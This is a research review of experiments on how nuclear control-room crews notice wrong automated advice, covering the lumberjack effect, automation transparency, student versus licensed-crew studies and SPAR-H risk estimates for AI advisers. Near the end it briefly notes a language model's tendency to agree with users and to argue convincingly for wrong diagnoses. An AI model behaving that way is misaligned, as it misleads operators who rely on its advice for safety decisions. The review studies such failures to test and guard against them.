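*Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study in which Halden researchers came close to testing wrong advice. They made a computerised procedure system fail at a training simulator. Such a system shows the procedure on a screen and compares the condition in each step with live plant data, showing a green tick if the plant meets the condition and a red cross if it does not. The researchers staged three failures, in which the system marked steps wrongly, lost the crew's place in the procedure or stopped working altogether.

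In a 2020 talk, Bye reported how participants, who were not licensed operators, responded to wrong marks, apparently in the same study. They noticed when the system put a cross against a condition that the plant met, but not when it put a tick against a condition that the plant did not meet. Bye gives no count of people, trials or missed errors, so we can't tell how often participants missed them.

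Some arithmetic suggests why people would check crosses and not ticks. Suppose the plant meets 90 of 100 conditions and the system marks 1 per cent of conditions wrongly in either direction (invented figures). On average it will show 10.8 crosses, of which 0.9 are wrong, and 89.2 ticks, of which 0.1 are wrong:

- wrong crosses: 0.9 / 10.8 ≈ 8 per cent
- wrong ticks: 0.1 / 89.2 ≈ 0.1 per cent

An operator who checks every cross finds an error about once in 12 checks, compared with about once in 900 for ticks. A cross also interrupts the work, which gives the operator another reason to look at the gauge, whereas a tick lets the crew move on.

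Plausible wrong advice is more like the tick. If an AI adviser reports an ordinary trip during a tube rupture, the crew can continue the procedure it already has open, and nothing prompts anyone to look for contrary evidence. If the adviser wrongly reports a rupture, the crew has to start a demanding procedure and will probably check the radiation monitors and steam generator levels first. An adviser's false reassurance could therefore be dangerous even if its false alarms are fairly safe. An experiment that averaged results across both kinds of error would not show this difference.

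The researchers did not see the lapse in a follow-up study at a nuclear plant's training simulator. According to Bye, the crew there checked everything because the plant's rules for conducting operations required it and the crew had trained that way. The two studies also differed in participants and setting, so the rule may not fully explain the difference. The result is still encouraging, because a plant can write such a rule and train people to follow it.

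Bye cites research by Kim, Jung and Kim on advanced control rooms, in which computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload, especially through confirmation tasks. Bye also asks what would happen in more complex situations. Checking everything would be harder with an AI adviser. Each tick in a computerised procedure refers to a condition that an operator can compare with the plant's displays, but an AI's diagnosis may depend on dozens of readings and how they changed over the last ten minutes.

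### The lumberjack effect

Much more research deals with the degree of automation, which is how much of a task people hand over to a machine. It rises as the machine takes on later stages of the work, from gathering information to analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out, and as the machine does more within each stage. A screen that plots steam generator levels has a low degree of automation. A display that names the fault has a higher degree, and a system that also carries out the procedure has the highest of the three.

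The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with software that guides a surgeon during an operation. More automated guidance should make the surgeon faster and more accurate and reduce the workload when it is right, but when it is wrong, the surgeon should do worse than one who had less help. The supposed reason is that people who no longer have to work out what is happening lose situation awareness, so they know less when they need to step in.

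The evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others, which covered 18 studies. To be included, a study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task, as well as either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. Across the studies, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also worse performance after failures and less situation awareness.

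If the effect holds in a control room, the best design depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose crews with a simple display succeed in 90 per cent of events when it is right and 75 per cent when it is wrong. With a more automated adviser, they succeed in 98 per cent and 40 per cent. These figures are invented. The two designs give the same overall success rate when the chance r that the advice is right satisfies:

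0.98r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.90r + 0.75(1 − r)

This gives r ≈ 0.81, above which the more automated adviser is better on average. But r has to be the adviser's accuracy in accidents that matter for safety. An adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary faults could fall well below 81 per cent when a sensor has also failed.

Slides published by the National Academies recommend automating diagnosis instead of decisions, which reduces the harm from a failure but also the benefit of correct advice. In a 2021 talk hosted by NASA, Wickens added that transparency can reduce this harm because it supports situation awareness. By the slides' recommendation, an AI adviser that only names a likely fault is a relatively cautious design.

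An AI diagnosis can replace more of the crew's thinking than the system's designers intend. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI advice often unintentionally automates a person's decision process instead of supporting it, and that the person risks becoming a passive supervisor. In a control room, the diagnosis largely determines which procedure the crew opens, so an operator who accepts it has in practice accepted a recommendation, even if the screen shows only the name of a fault.

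### How much of the evidence comes from experts

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden institute have spent years questioning whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone but students. Two of the four used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic scenario. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

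For each of these studies, they list the correlation between the degree of automation and the outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The pilots' routine performance improved with more automation (a correlation of 1), as the effect predicts. In one of the military studies, routine performance got worse (−0.816). Every other correlation listed for the four studies is zero, including all six for the air traffic controllers.

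A zero here does not show that automation had no effect, because the ranking behind these correlations depends on which differences were statistically significant, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness who joined the dispute in 2024, notes that one of the military studies had only six participants and the other had three in each condition. She reads the study of 20 controllers as support for the lumberjack effect, because they did better with the aid in normal situations and showed a trend towards doing worse with an unreliable aid than with none. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven, so the trend is weak evidence for either side.

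The four studies are too few and too small to show whether experts are protected from the lumberjack effect. They do show that the strong overall result from the 18 studies is mostly about students.

### A test with licensed crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The data apparently come from a Halden experiment run in 2002 for another purpose. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual operation.

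Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step, and the crew was expected to close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the relief system open again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve each time. Each crew went through four variants with different valves and disturbances.

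More automation did not make the crews slower or less successful at handling the failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in the awareness scores.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, compare this result with an earlier experiment on automated procedures, which used a simulator from the French utility EDF. In that experiment, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the experiment is weak evidence about crews that rely on one.

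Jamieson and Skraaning also went back to a 2009 Halden experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power and operators stepped in when something failed. They searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of the plant's state and found 17 probable cases. After process experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

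### Objections and replies

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 test. The most important for AI advice is that the procedure system kept working when the valve broke. It never suggested a wrong step or hid the valve's condition from the crew. Wickens and colleagues think a working support system might well help a crew manage a fault elsewhere in the plant, which would explain why more support did no harm.

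Endsley defends the test on this point, because many real accidents begin with a fault that the automation cannot handle. Both positions are reasonable. The test is relevant to a crew whose AI adviser stops being useful during an unusual fault, but it provides almost no evidence about an adviser that keeps working and gives the wrong diagnosis.

The measure of situation awareness is also in dispute. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant measurements, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators might already have worked out what had happened.

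Jamieson and Skraaning reply that nobody has a fully validated measure of awareness for this kind of work, and that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions would disturb it. They developed the questionnaire as a simpler substitute for tracking whether operators looked at the right displays. Their defence of this compromise is fair, but the objection still matters for AI advice, because an operator catches a wrong diagnosis by knowing the actual readings. The higher scores don't show that crews with more automation knew those readings better.

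The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better. They reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more trouble staying involved as the degree of automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could also explain them. That is possible, but the operators may also have noticed a difficulty that four similar scenarios were too few to reveal.

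With eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that it may have been somewhat underpowered, and report a second analysis that added data from two more scenarios. This analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and they again found none. A large effect on handling the stuck valve is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible and could still matter in a risk assessment, where the errors of interest are already rare.

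Endsley also doubts that the crews were still surprised after their first stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer, because some never found the blocking valve and others found it in one scenario but were slow to use it in the next. This shows the task stayed difficult, but the crews may still have been expecting a fault, unlike a crew on an ordinary shift.

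The last of the five objections is that the 2020 test did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both halves of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning still held to their sceptical conclusion in a reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

Endsley also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She classifies 58 per cent as cases in which pilots had lost situation awareness and 27 per cent as cases of confusion about what the automation was doing. These pilots were trained professionals, so expertise clearly does not prevent such failures. But the list leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident, and it does not compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones, so it does not support the claim that each increase in automation makes such failures worse.

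### A scale that is hard to apply

The dispute assumes that researchers can rank systems by their degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried this with six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment. Plant experts had already classified the scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning counted the automatic devices involved and measured how long each was active and how often operators had to take over. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios, and none matched the experts' classification.

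Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on several airlines that trained pilots to think in fixed levels of automation. The airlines later dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot's functions in ways that do not fit a simple ranking from low to high automation.

An AI adviser that answers questions would be especially hard to rank by degree of automation, because the degree depends on what the crew asks. If the crew asks for the trend in steam generator level, the adviser only gathers information. A minute later, it may name a fault, and if the supervisor asks what to do next, it recommends a decision. An analyst therefore could not look up one value for the product and would need to know how crews use it when they are busy.

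Other researchers still find a scale of degrees of automation useful. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one from a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. They compared several degrees in a simulated steam generator control task. What they call consensual operation (D7) and high automation (D8) had the best combined effectiveness.

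The result suggests that operators can perform well without the most manual arrangement. But a ranking by combined effectiveness does not show which arrangement is safest when the automation is wrong. In addition, the operators' task was to control a process, whereas a crew with an AI adviser has to judge a diagnosis. For such an adviser, the experiment is mainly useful as a source of designs to compare, and the arrangement in which the operator consents to an action should be tested with proposed actions that are mistaken.

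### When showing more helps

If losing touch with the plant is the problem, showing operators what the automation is doing should help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on this with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two covered automation of individual plant components, such as controllers that hold a pressure steady and interlocks that block unsafe actions. Crews appeared to perform better when the displays showed what these devices were doing.

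In the third experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out procedures, while separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefit did not appear, so Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle from components to agents.

The difference may lie in what operators have to understand. An operator can see at a glance from a display that a controller is opening a valve because pressure is high. An agent working through a procedure pursues a goal over many steps, so an operator who wants to challenge it has to compare the whole plan with the condition of the plant. Separate displays also take attention away from the plant. The third experiment does not show which of these mattered, or whether a better display would have worked.

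An AI adviser falls between the two kinds of automation. It takes no action, so the crew need not track what it has changed. But its reasoning can be as long as an agent's plan, and a language model's account of that reasoning may be wrong even when it is easy to read. The successful experiments therefore give little reason to expect an explanation panel to protect a crew. Simple facts of the kind that helped with components, such as which sensors the adviser is using and which have failed, seem more likely to help. The third experiment is the closer precedent for an AI agent that operates equipment itself, and it provides no evidence that displaying the agent's activity will keep operators able to step in.

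Research on military decision aids has produced similarly mixed results. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, the leading model of what an agent should show its users. More transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but the results for workload and awareness were weak or inconsistent. The tests are also hard to compare because the designers put different information on screens meant to follow the same model.

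Skraaning and colleagues also warn that "transparency" has an opposite sense in fields such as remote operation, where transparent technology is so unobtrusive that people feel they are working on the task directly. They connect this sense with two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had deliberately made a flight control function run unnoticed. A utility that orders a "transparent" adviser should therefore specify which sense it means.

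### Automation that fails while working as designed

The 737 MAX crashes are also the main example in Halden's work on systemic automation failure. The flight control function worked as its designers intended, but it received unreliable sensor data. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly, counting only breakdowns in the automation itself, such as a programming error, or too broadly, counting any misunderstanding by its users.

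*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists several forms of systemic failure. Faulty sensors can make automation behave erratically. Two automatic systems can work against each other. An automatic system can also compensate for a broken component so well that nobody notices the fault. Finally, automation can operate in conditions its designers never planned for, without any sign that it has reached its limits.

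Palo Verde was a systemic failure in this sense, because the logic tree worked as written but relied on misleading monitor readings. This part of the research applies quite directly to AI, because it concerns the data an adviser receives and the conditions in which the adviser works.

Research on systemic automation failures so far lacks measurements of operators. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used a systemic failure. For nuclear plants, Halden has set up a compact laboratory with a simulator of one small modular reactor, where operators work alone through scenarios with systemic failures. Skraaning says the laboratory aims to measure how these failures affect performance and safety, and to test ways to help operators handle them. In one type of scenario, the automation continues to work toward its goal and masks a fault in the plant.

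These experiments could supply some of the data that Bye's argument needs. Failing to notice that conventional automation is acting on a false reading is similar to failing to notice that a classifier is doing so. But a single operator has no colleague to raise a doubt, so the error rates may not match those of a crew.

### People who believed they were working with an AI

One experiment directly compared failures of conventional automation with failures of an AI, though not in a control room. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes how Demir and colleagues asked teams of three to photograph targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team was presented as an AI but was a person working for the researchers. In some cases this "AI" misunderstood requests, and in others a display stopped showing the aircraft's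 location.

The two real team members worked around the display failure by telling each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, only teams that kept repeating the request got their photograph. Many gave up and moved on to the next target. Some participants assumed they were at fault, because they were new to the task and thought the AI should know better.

This is the best evidence here that people may respond to AI differently from older automation, but it has a clear weakness because the failures differed in kind as well as in source. A missing location is obvious and a colleague can supply it, while a misunderstanding is harder to identify and fix. Perhaps the teams would have reacted the same way to a conventional program that misunderstood them. Licensed operators also know their plant far better than these participants knew their task, so they would probably be less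 ready to blame themselves. A newly licensed operator might still hesitate if the adviser had been right for a year.

### What carries over to AI advice

Some findings on conventional automation depend on how people check things, so they probably hold for any adviser. Crews are likely to miss false reassurance more often than a false alarm, whether the reassurance is a green tick or a sentence from a language model. A firm rule about checking should reduce this difference, provided the crew knows what to check. Bad sensor data will cause errors in an AI adviser's output much as it does in other automation. An analyst doing a human reliability analysis (HRA) could use these findings now to identify possible errors, before anyone has measured how often they occur.

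The lumberjack effect is less well established. It justifies testing an AI adviser in failure as well as in normal use, but it does not provide a multiplier for a human error probability (HEP). The Halden test does not justify assuming that licensed crews are immune to the effect, because its procedure system never misled them. The benefit of transparency should not be assumed to extend to language models without new tests, because it did not extend from component automation to an automated agent in the same kind of simulator.

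The older experiments on conventional automation have no findings that apply to a language model's tendency to agree with its users or to give convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

A direct comparison would settle much of this question. Licensed crews would face the same accident and receive the same wrong diagnosis from either a conventional rule-based display or a language model. Both systems would have been correct equally often during crew training and would use the same plant data. The errors would include both false reassurance and false alarms. Some runs would include correct advice, so that crews who rejected all advice would not appear to have good judgment.

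A third group of crews should see the conventional display labeled as an AI. If they accept the wrong diagnosis more often than crews who see the same display without the label, their expectations of AI are part of the cause. If only the language model's version increases acceptance, the wording or the conversation is more likely to be the cause. To separate the effect of a persuasive explanation from that of the model's tendency to agree with the crew, the researchers could then set the model's answers in advance for some crews and let others question it freely.

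If crews accepted the wrong diagnosis in about 20 per cent of runs with every version, in a study large enough to detect a meaningful difference, Bye's position would be much stronger, and analysts could start using data from conventional advisers. If the rate was instead 20 per cent with the conventional display and 50 per cent with the language model, an analyst who had used the 20 per cent figure for both would have underestimated how often crews made this error with the language model by a factor of two and a half.

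## Whether students and simplified simulators can stand in for licensed crews

Comparing a language model with a conventional display would take about 78 licensed crews, 39 in each group, if each crew did one run. That would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in the last example, between acceptance rates of 20 and 50 per cent. Halden's laboratory had one licensed crew in its studies in 2022 and seven in 2023, according to the NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*. At the 2023 rate, studying 78 crews would take about 11 years. Because licensed crews are scarce, specialists also disagree about how much of the work students on simpler simulators could do.

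### Why crews are scarce

Halden researchers also collected data from three crews at plants' own training simulators between 2021 and 2023. Licensed crews came to Halden again in 2024, but the NEA does not say how many, and nobody seems to have published a later count. The programme's budget of €14.58 million for 2024 to 2026 covers research on how people make uncertain decisions with decision aids, but it must also cover many other topics, such as decommissioning and cybersecurity.

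Each crew could do several runs, which would reduce the number of crews needed. But a crew that has noticed one mistake by the adviser will probably check it more carefully in the next run, so the later runs would no longer show how an unsuspecting crew behaves.

US plants have their own training simulators, but they are busy. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1992 survey in which plants used their simulators an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week. A training simulator also has to match its plant closely, so researchers cannot easily add a new display. Research simulators are more flexible, but there are fewer of them and their owners have trouble finding qualified operators.

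Many researchers use students instead of licensed crews. For *InSight-R* (2025), a study of errors caused by control-room interfaces, six graduate students produced about three hours of recordings. The researchers offered the students a reward for the fastest performance to put them under pressure.

### What the main data sources record

The NRC has several sources of data on operators. In experiments at Halden, researchers choose the accident and can change one condition at a time. SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) is an NRC database of how licensed operators perform in training scenarios. At the Human Performance Test Facility, which the NRC runs with the University of Central Florida, students and former operators carry out control-room tasks. Researchers there record accuracy and response times, ask participants about their workload, and measure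 brain and heart activity.

South Korea's main source of human reliability data is HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), a framework from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Analysts study recordings of licensed crews in training, along with logs of alarms, plant conditions and controls used. They sort the crews' work into 22 task types, such as reading a value, moving to another procedure or diagnosing a fault. For each type, they divide the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error to get an error probability.

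Training records supply far more runs than visits to Halden. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes 165 HuREX runs from fully digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019. In 11 of these, a steam generator tube ruptured and the radiation detectors on the steam side failed, much as at Palo Verde. In another 11, the computerised procedure system failed during a tube rupture.

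The 22 task types do not cover advice from an AI, and neither do the error categories, which include omitting a task and using the wrong device. If a crew accepted a wrong diagnosis from an adviser, an analyst could record a diagnosis error, but the code would not show that the diagnosis came from the adviser. The NRC's brief descriptions of the Halden experiments and SACADA do not mention a field for AI advice, but they do not list every field. The Test Facility comes closest to recording such advice. In one experiment, its researchers recorded whether an automated recommendation was right and whether the participant approved it.

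HuREX also has very little data on diagnosis without an adviser. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants*, count only 12 opportunities for diagnosis among almost 32,000 opportunities of all kinds. The crews made no diagnosis errors, but even with a true error probability of 22 per cent they would have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 12 right:

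(1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 0.05

An analyst who wanted to know how much an AI adviser changes the rate of wrong diagnoses would therefore lack a firm starting figure.

### Students and operators on the same simulator

INL developed Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that runs on a laptop, to collect more data at lower cost. One person operates it, using short procedures modelled on a real plant's. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* presents Rancor as a complement to full-scope studies with licensed operators.

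In the 2022 study, Park and colleagues compared 20 Korean operators, 19 of them licensed, with 20 nuclear engineering students. Each person worked through six scenarios from a set that included start-ups, pump failures and a tube rupture with a failed indicator. The students made 78 errors in 8,307 opportunities (0.94 per cent) and the operators made 54 in 8,368 (0.65 per cent).

In a second analysis of this experiment, *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) found that the difference in error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The students also reported a heavier workload. The gap in errors was not detectably larger in abnormal events than in normal operation, although experience should matter most when something goes wrong. Participants may need little experience to handle Rancor's accidents,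 because they can follow a short procedure.

Students can close much of this gap with practice. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects*, had 16 students use Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart. The students' error rate fell from 2.36 per cent to 0.67 per cent, close to the 0.59 per cent the researchers report for the earlier group of operators. They were still slower, taking 6.5 seconds per task compared with the operators' 4.8. However, the comparison favours the students because they were in their fourth session and the operators were in their first.

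Students' self-ratings were a less reliable substitute for operators'. The 16 students rated their own situation awareness far higher than the operators rated theirs (33.6 compared with 20.2 after the last session), and Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The 20 students in the earlier experiment rated theirs slightly lower than the operators did. A researcher who judged an AI adviser's display by students' ratings could therefore reach opposite conclusions with different groups.

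The choice of simulator can matter more than the choice of participant. In the HuREX task type for continuous adjustments, such as cooling the reactor with bypass valves, licensed crews on full-scope simulators took a wrong action in 9 of 556 opportunities (1.6 per cent). On the simplified Rancor simulator, operators erred in 15 of 43 (35 per cent) and students in 22 of 44 (50 per cent). The tasks and controls were not identical, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. But replacing the students with licensed operators probably would not have made Rancor's error rates realistic for this task.

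Park and colleagues hope to develop a model that converts results from students on simple simulators into estimates for operators on full-scope ones. They found that error probabilities for the same task type differed by up to about sixty times between HuREX and Rancor, so the model would have to adjust some results heavily. Researchers can study only 12 of the 22 task types on Rancor. These exclude a supervisor's instructions to a colleague and diagnosis, so the model would have no Rancor data on diagnosis errors, which matter most for an AI adviser.

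*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that students and former operators showed similar trends in workload and performance. But the researchers had removed 43 per cent of the controls from the students' panels to make the work about equally hard for both groups. The results support using students to find out which tasks are more demanding, though they do not show that students would perform as well as operators in a real control room.

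### Errors that students can catch

In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) restrict students to skill-based and rule-based tasks. A skill-based task is a practised action, such as opening a valve, and a rule-based task applies an instruction to a situation it covers. Students do not do knowledge-based tasks, which require reasoning from an understanding of the plant because no rule fits.

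A later experiment shows how well novices can catch wrong advice when they have a rule. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 people with no experience of nuclear control rooms approve or reject the output of an automated aid, which was wrong in 6 of 45 steps. Participants knew that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. In one task, it suggested a rate for changing the plant's power, and they were to reject any rate above 50 megawatts per minute.

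They responded correctly in 97.3 per cent of these steps. Two of the 20 suggested rates were wrong, so someone who approved everything would have scored 90 per cent. The average participant made about 0.53 mistakes in 20 steps. Even if every mistake was the approval of a wrong rate, participants approved at most about 27 per cent of the wrong rates:

0.53 / 2 ≈ 0.27

In another task, participants checked whether a valve or instrument was in the state the aid reported. Two of 17 reports were wrong, and they responded correctly 94.4 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, participants accepted at most about 47 per cent of the wrong reports.

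These are upper limits because the published averages combine wrong approvals with wrong rejections. Watkins and colleagues also report a measure of "automation dependence", defined as how often participants followed the aid's recommendation. For these two tasks, however, its formula is the same as the accuracy formula, so a correct rejection counts as dependence. The measure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people follow wrong advice.

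The experiment shows that novices can catch errors when they know exactly what to compare. But participants also had to watch 12 other gauges during the scenario, and they noticed only about 58 per cent of the drops they were supposed to report. This suggests a weakness that would matter with an AI adviser, because an operator may similarly have to find contrary evidence without being told where to look. Years of training in scanning a control room might help, but only a test with operators could show how much.

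Students are well suited to questions about the display itself. In the same experiment, the aid highlighted either the exact control a participant needed or a larger area that contained it. With the larger area, participants rated the mental demand higher (31 compared with 24 on a 100-point scale), but their accuracy did not change significantly. Researchers could also use students to test whether people can read an adviser's list of failed sensors or notice that its data are two minutes old.

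Students could also show whether a confidence cue changes how often people check the AI's answers, which INL researchers plan to test with colour-coded answers. If students check low-confidence answers more often, the cue is at least noticeable and easy to understand. The size of the effect might differ for operators, who have their own idea of when a diagnosis is doubtful.

### Errors that need expertise or a crew

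Rejecting the hypothetical false explanation of the Palo Verde alarms described earlier requires knowledge of nitrogen-16, which students cannot be expected to have. An experimenter could teach them about it beforehand, but that would give away the answer. The experiment needs to test whether operators who learned about nitrogen-16 years ago would remember it when a plausible explanation appeared on the screen.

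The way a crew challenges advice is equally hard to study with one participant. In the Test Facility experiment, the other two crew members were researchers following a script, so they could not spontaneously object to the aid's output. In Rancor, the participant has no other crew members. In their review of accident research for TEAM-SimHRA, Xiao and colleagues conclude that crews' results depend less on individual technical competence than on how well the members share information and speak up. They write that the operators at Three Mile Island could have recognised the loss of coolant if they had pooled what they knew.

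If that is right, testing even highly skilled operators individually could give misleading results. An operator working alone might accept an adviser's wrong diagnosis that a colleague would have questioned. An operator might also doubt the diagnosis when alone but keep quiet in a crew whose supervisor had already agreed with the adviser. Three students could play these roles, but a student "supervisor" would not have the authority of someone who has run the shift for ten years.

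### Experts may rely on advice too much

Students don't necessarily give more pessimistic results than licensed crews. Watkins and colleagues cite a review that found experienced operators tend to trust and rely on a well-designed automated system more than novices do. Knowing a system should also help people judge when to trust it, so experience could reduce over-reliance in some situations and increase it in others.

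Other evidence is mixed. The pilots described earlier followed false alerts despite their training, and the Palo Verde operators had learned from their exercises to expect a radiation alarm. A student without that training might have found the alarm's absence less reassuring. However, Watkins and colleagues mention a study in which experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand, although automatic resetting was faster and took less effort.

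The Rancor experiment provides slight evidence that experience can encourage shortcuts. Operators made fewer errors overall than students but left out more tasks (16 compared with 4). Nine of the operators' omissions occurred when they had to move from one procedure step to another, compared with two of the students'. A few individuals could account for this difference, and Rancor was not giving participants advice, so the result is little evidence about reliance on AI. It shows that operators' errors can differ in kind from students' errors.

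These findings also make it hard to correct student results with a simple multiplier. An analyst who assumes that experts are more careful might halve the students' rate of accepting wrong advice. If operators who had used the adviser successfully for a year were less careful than students, halving the rate would make the estimate worse.

Watkins and colleagues also argue for using novices because operators, too, will lack experience when plants introduce new designs. Licensed operators will be new to the equipment, but they will still know how a reactor behaves and may use that knowledge to reject an AI adviser's recommendations.

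### Matching the study to the question

*The use of simulators in human factors studies within the nuclear industry* (2011) discussed which research questions suit which kinds of simulator. In studies of AI advisers, the choice of participants can depend on what a person needs in order to notice that the advice is wrong. If a short training session can teach it without giving away the answer, students are suitable. If it takes knowledge of the plant, the participants should be licensed operators, and if it depends on a colleague speaking up, they should be a complete crew.

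The simulator has to contain the evidence that contradicts the AI's advice. A simplified simulator is enough if that evidence is a number on the same screen as the advice. If operators would have to notice a trend on another panel or the absence of an expected alarm, the simulator must also include that panel or the alarm system.

Former operators are a useful group between students and licensed crews. Hughes and colleagues recruited 48 of them, in 24 pairs, for one experiment. Former operators know how reactors work, but they may no longer have the habits that a plant's current training and rules produce. They could test whether a scenario is realistic and whether its wrong advice is believable before researchers use a licensed crew's time on it.

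| Research question | Participants | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read the adviser's display and see how old its data are? | Students | Simplified |
| Does a confidence cue change how often people check? | Students, then licensed operators | Simplified, then full-scope |
| Does knowledge of the plant expose a wrong diagnosis? | Licensed operators, with students for comparison | Full-scope |
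| Do crew members challenge a diagnosis that their supervisor accepts? | Complete licensed crews | Full-scope |
| What human error probability (HEP) should a risk assessment use? | Complete licensed crews | Full-scope, with the plant's own procedures |

Researchers could test ten designs for the confidence cue on students and take the best two to licensed operators. If a cue made students check more often but operators check less often, the researchers should go by the operators' result.

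## How data on operators and AI would enter a risk assessment

Suppose researchers found that licensed crews follow an AI adviser's wrong diagnosis in 30 per cent of trials. An analyst could not enter 0.30 as the human error probability (HEP), because the adviser would usually be right and crews that rejected its wrong advice could still make other mistakes. Bye expects present methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) to handle this. Hildebrandt worked through three of them, SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA, and concluded that all three need extending, according to a summary on Nuclear AI Wiki.

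The methods are easiest to compare on a single task. A steam generator tube ruptures, the gauges work, and the crew has to recognise the rupture and find the damaged generator. An AI adviser names a probable cause, which is usually right, but it sometimes reports an ordinary trip instead.

### SPAR-H: a multiplier for the adviser

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is the simplest of the three. In the NRC's five steps, the analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates eight performance shaping factors, calculates the human error probability (HEP), adjusts it for dependence on earlier errors, and checks it against a minimum value. A diagnosis starts with a nominal HEP of 0.01, which the analyst multiplies by a number for each of these eight factors, including available time, stress, training and the quality of the displays.

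SPAR-H has no factor for AI advice, so the analyst might count the adviser as part of the displays. Good displays have a multiplier of 0.5 and misleading ones have a multiplier of 50. If everything else is ordinary, the HEP is:

- with right advice: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- with wrong advice: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

If the adviser is wrong in 5 per cent of ruptures (an invented figure), the average is about 0.030:

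0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.030

An analyst who rated the displays "good" because the adviser is right 19 times out of 20 would get 0.005, a sixth of that. The multipliers predate today's AI advisers, so neither result is evidence about those advisers. But the gap shows how much an analyst can miss by giving the adviser a single rating.

Hildebrandt suggests adding multipliers for the AI's reliability and for how well operators' trust matches it. A reliability multiplier would blend events in which the AI's advice is right with events in which it is wrong. The analyst would do better to calculate the two cases separately and then weight them.

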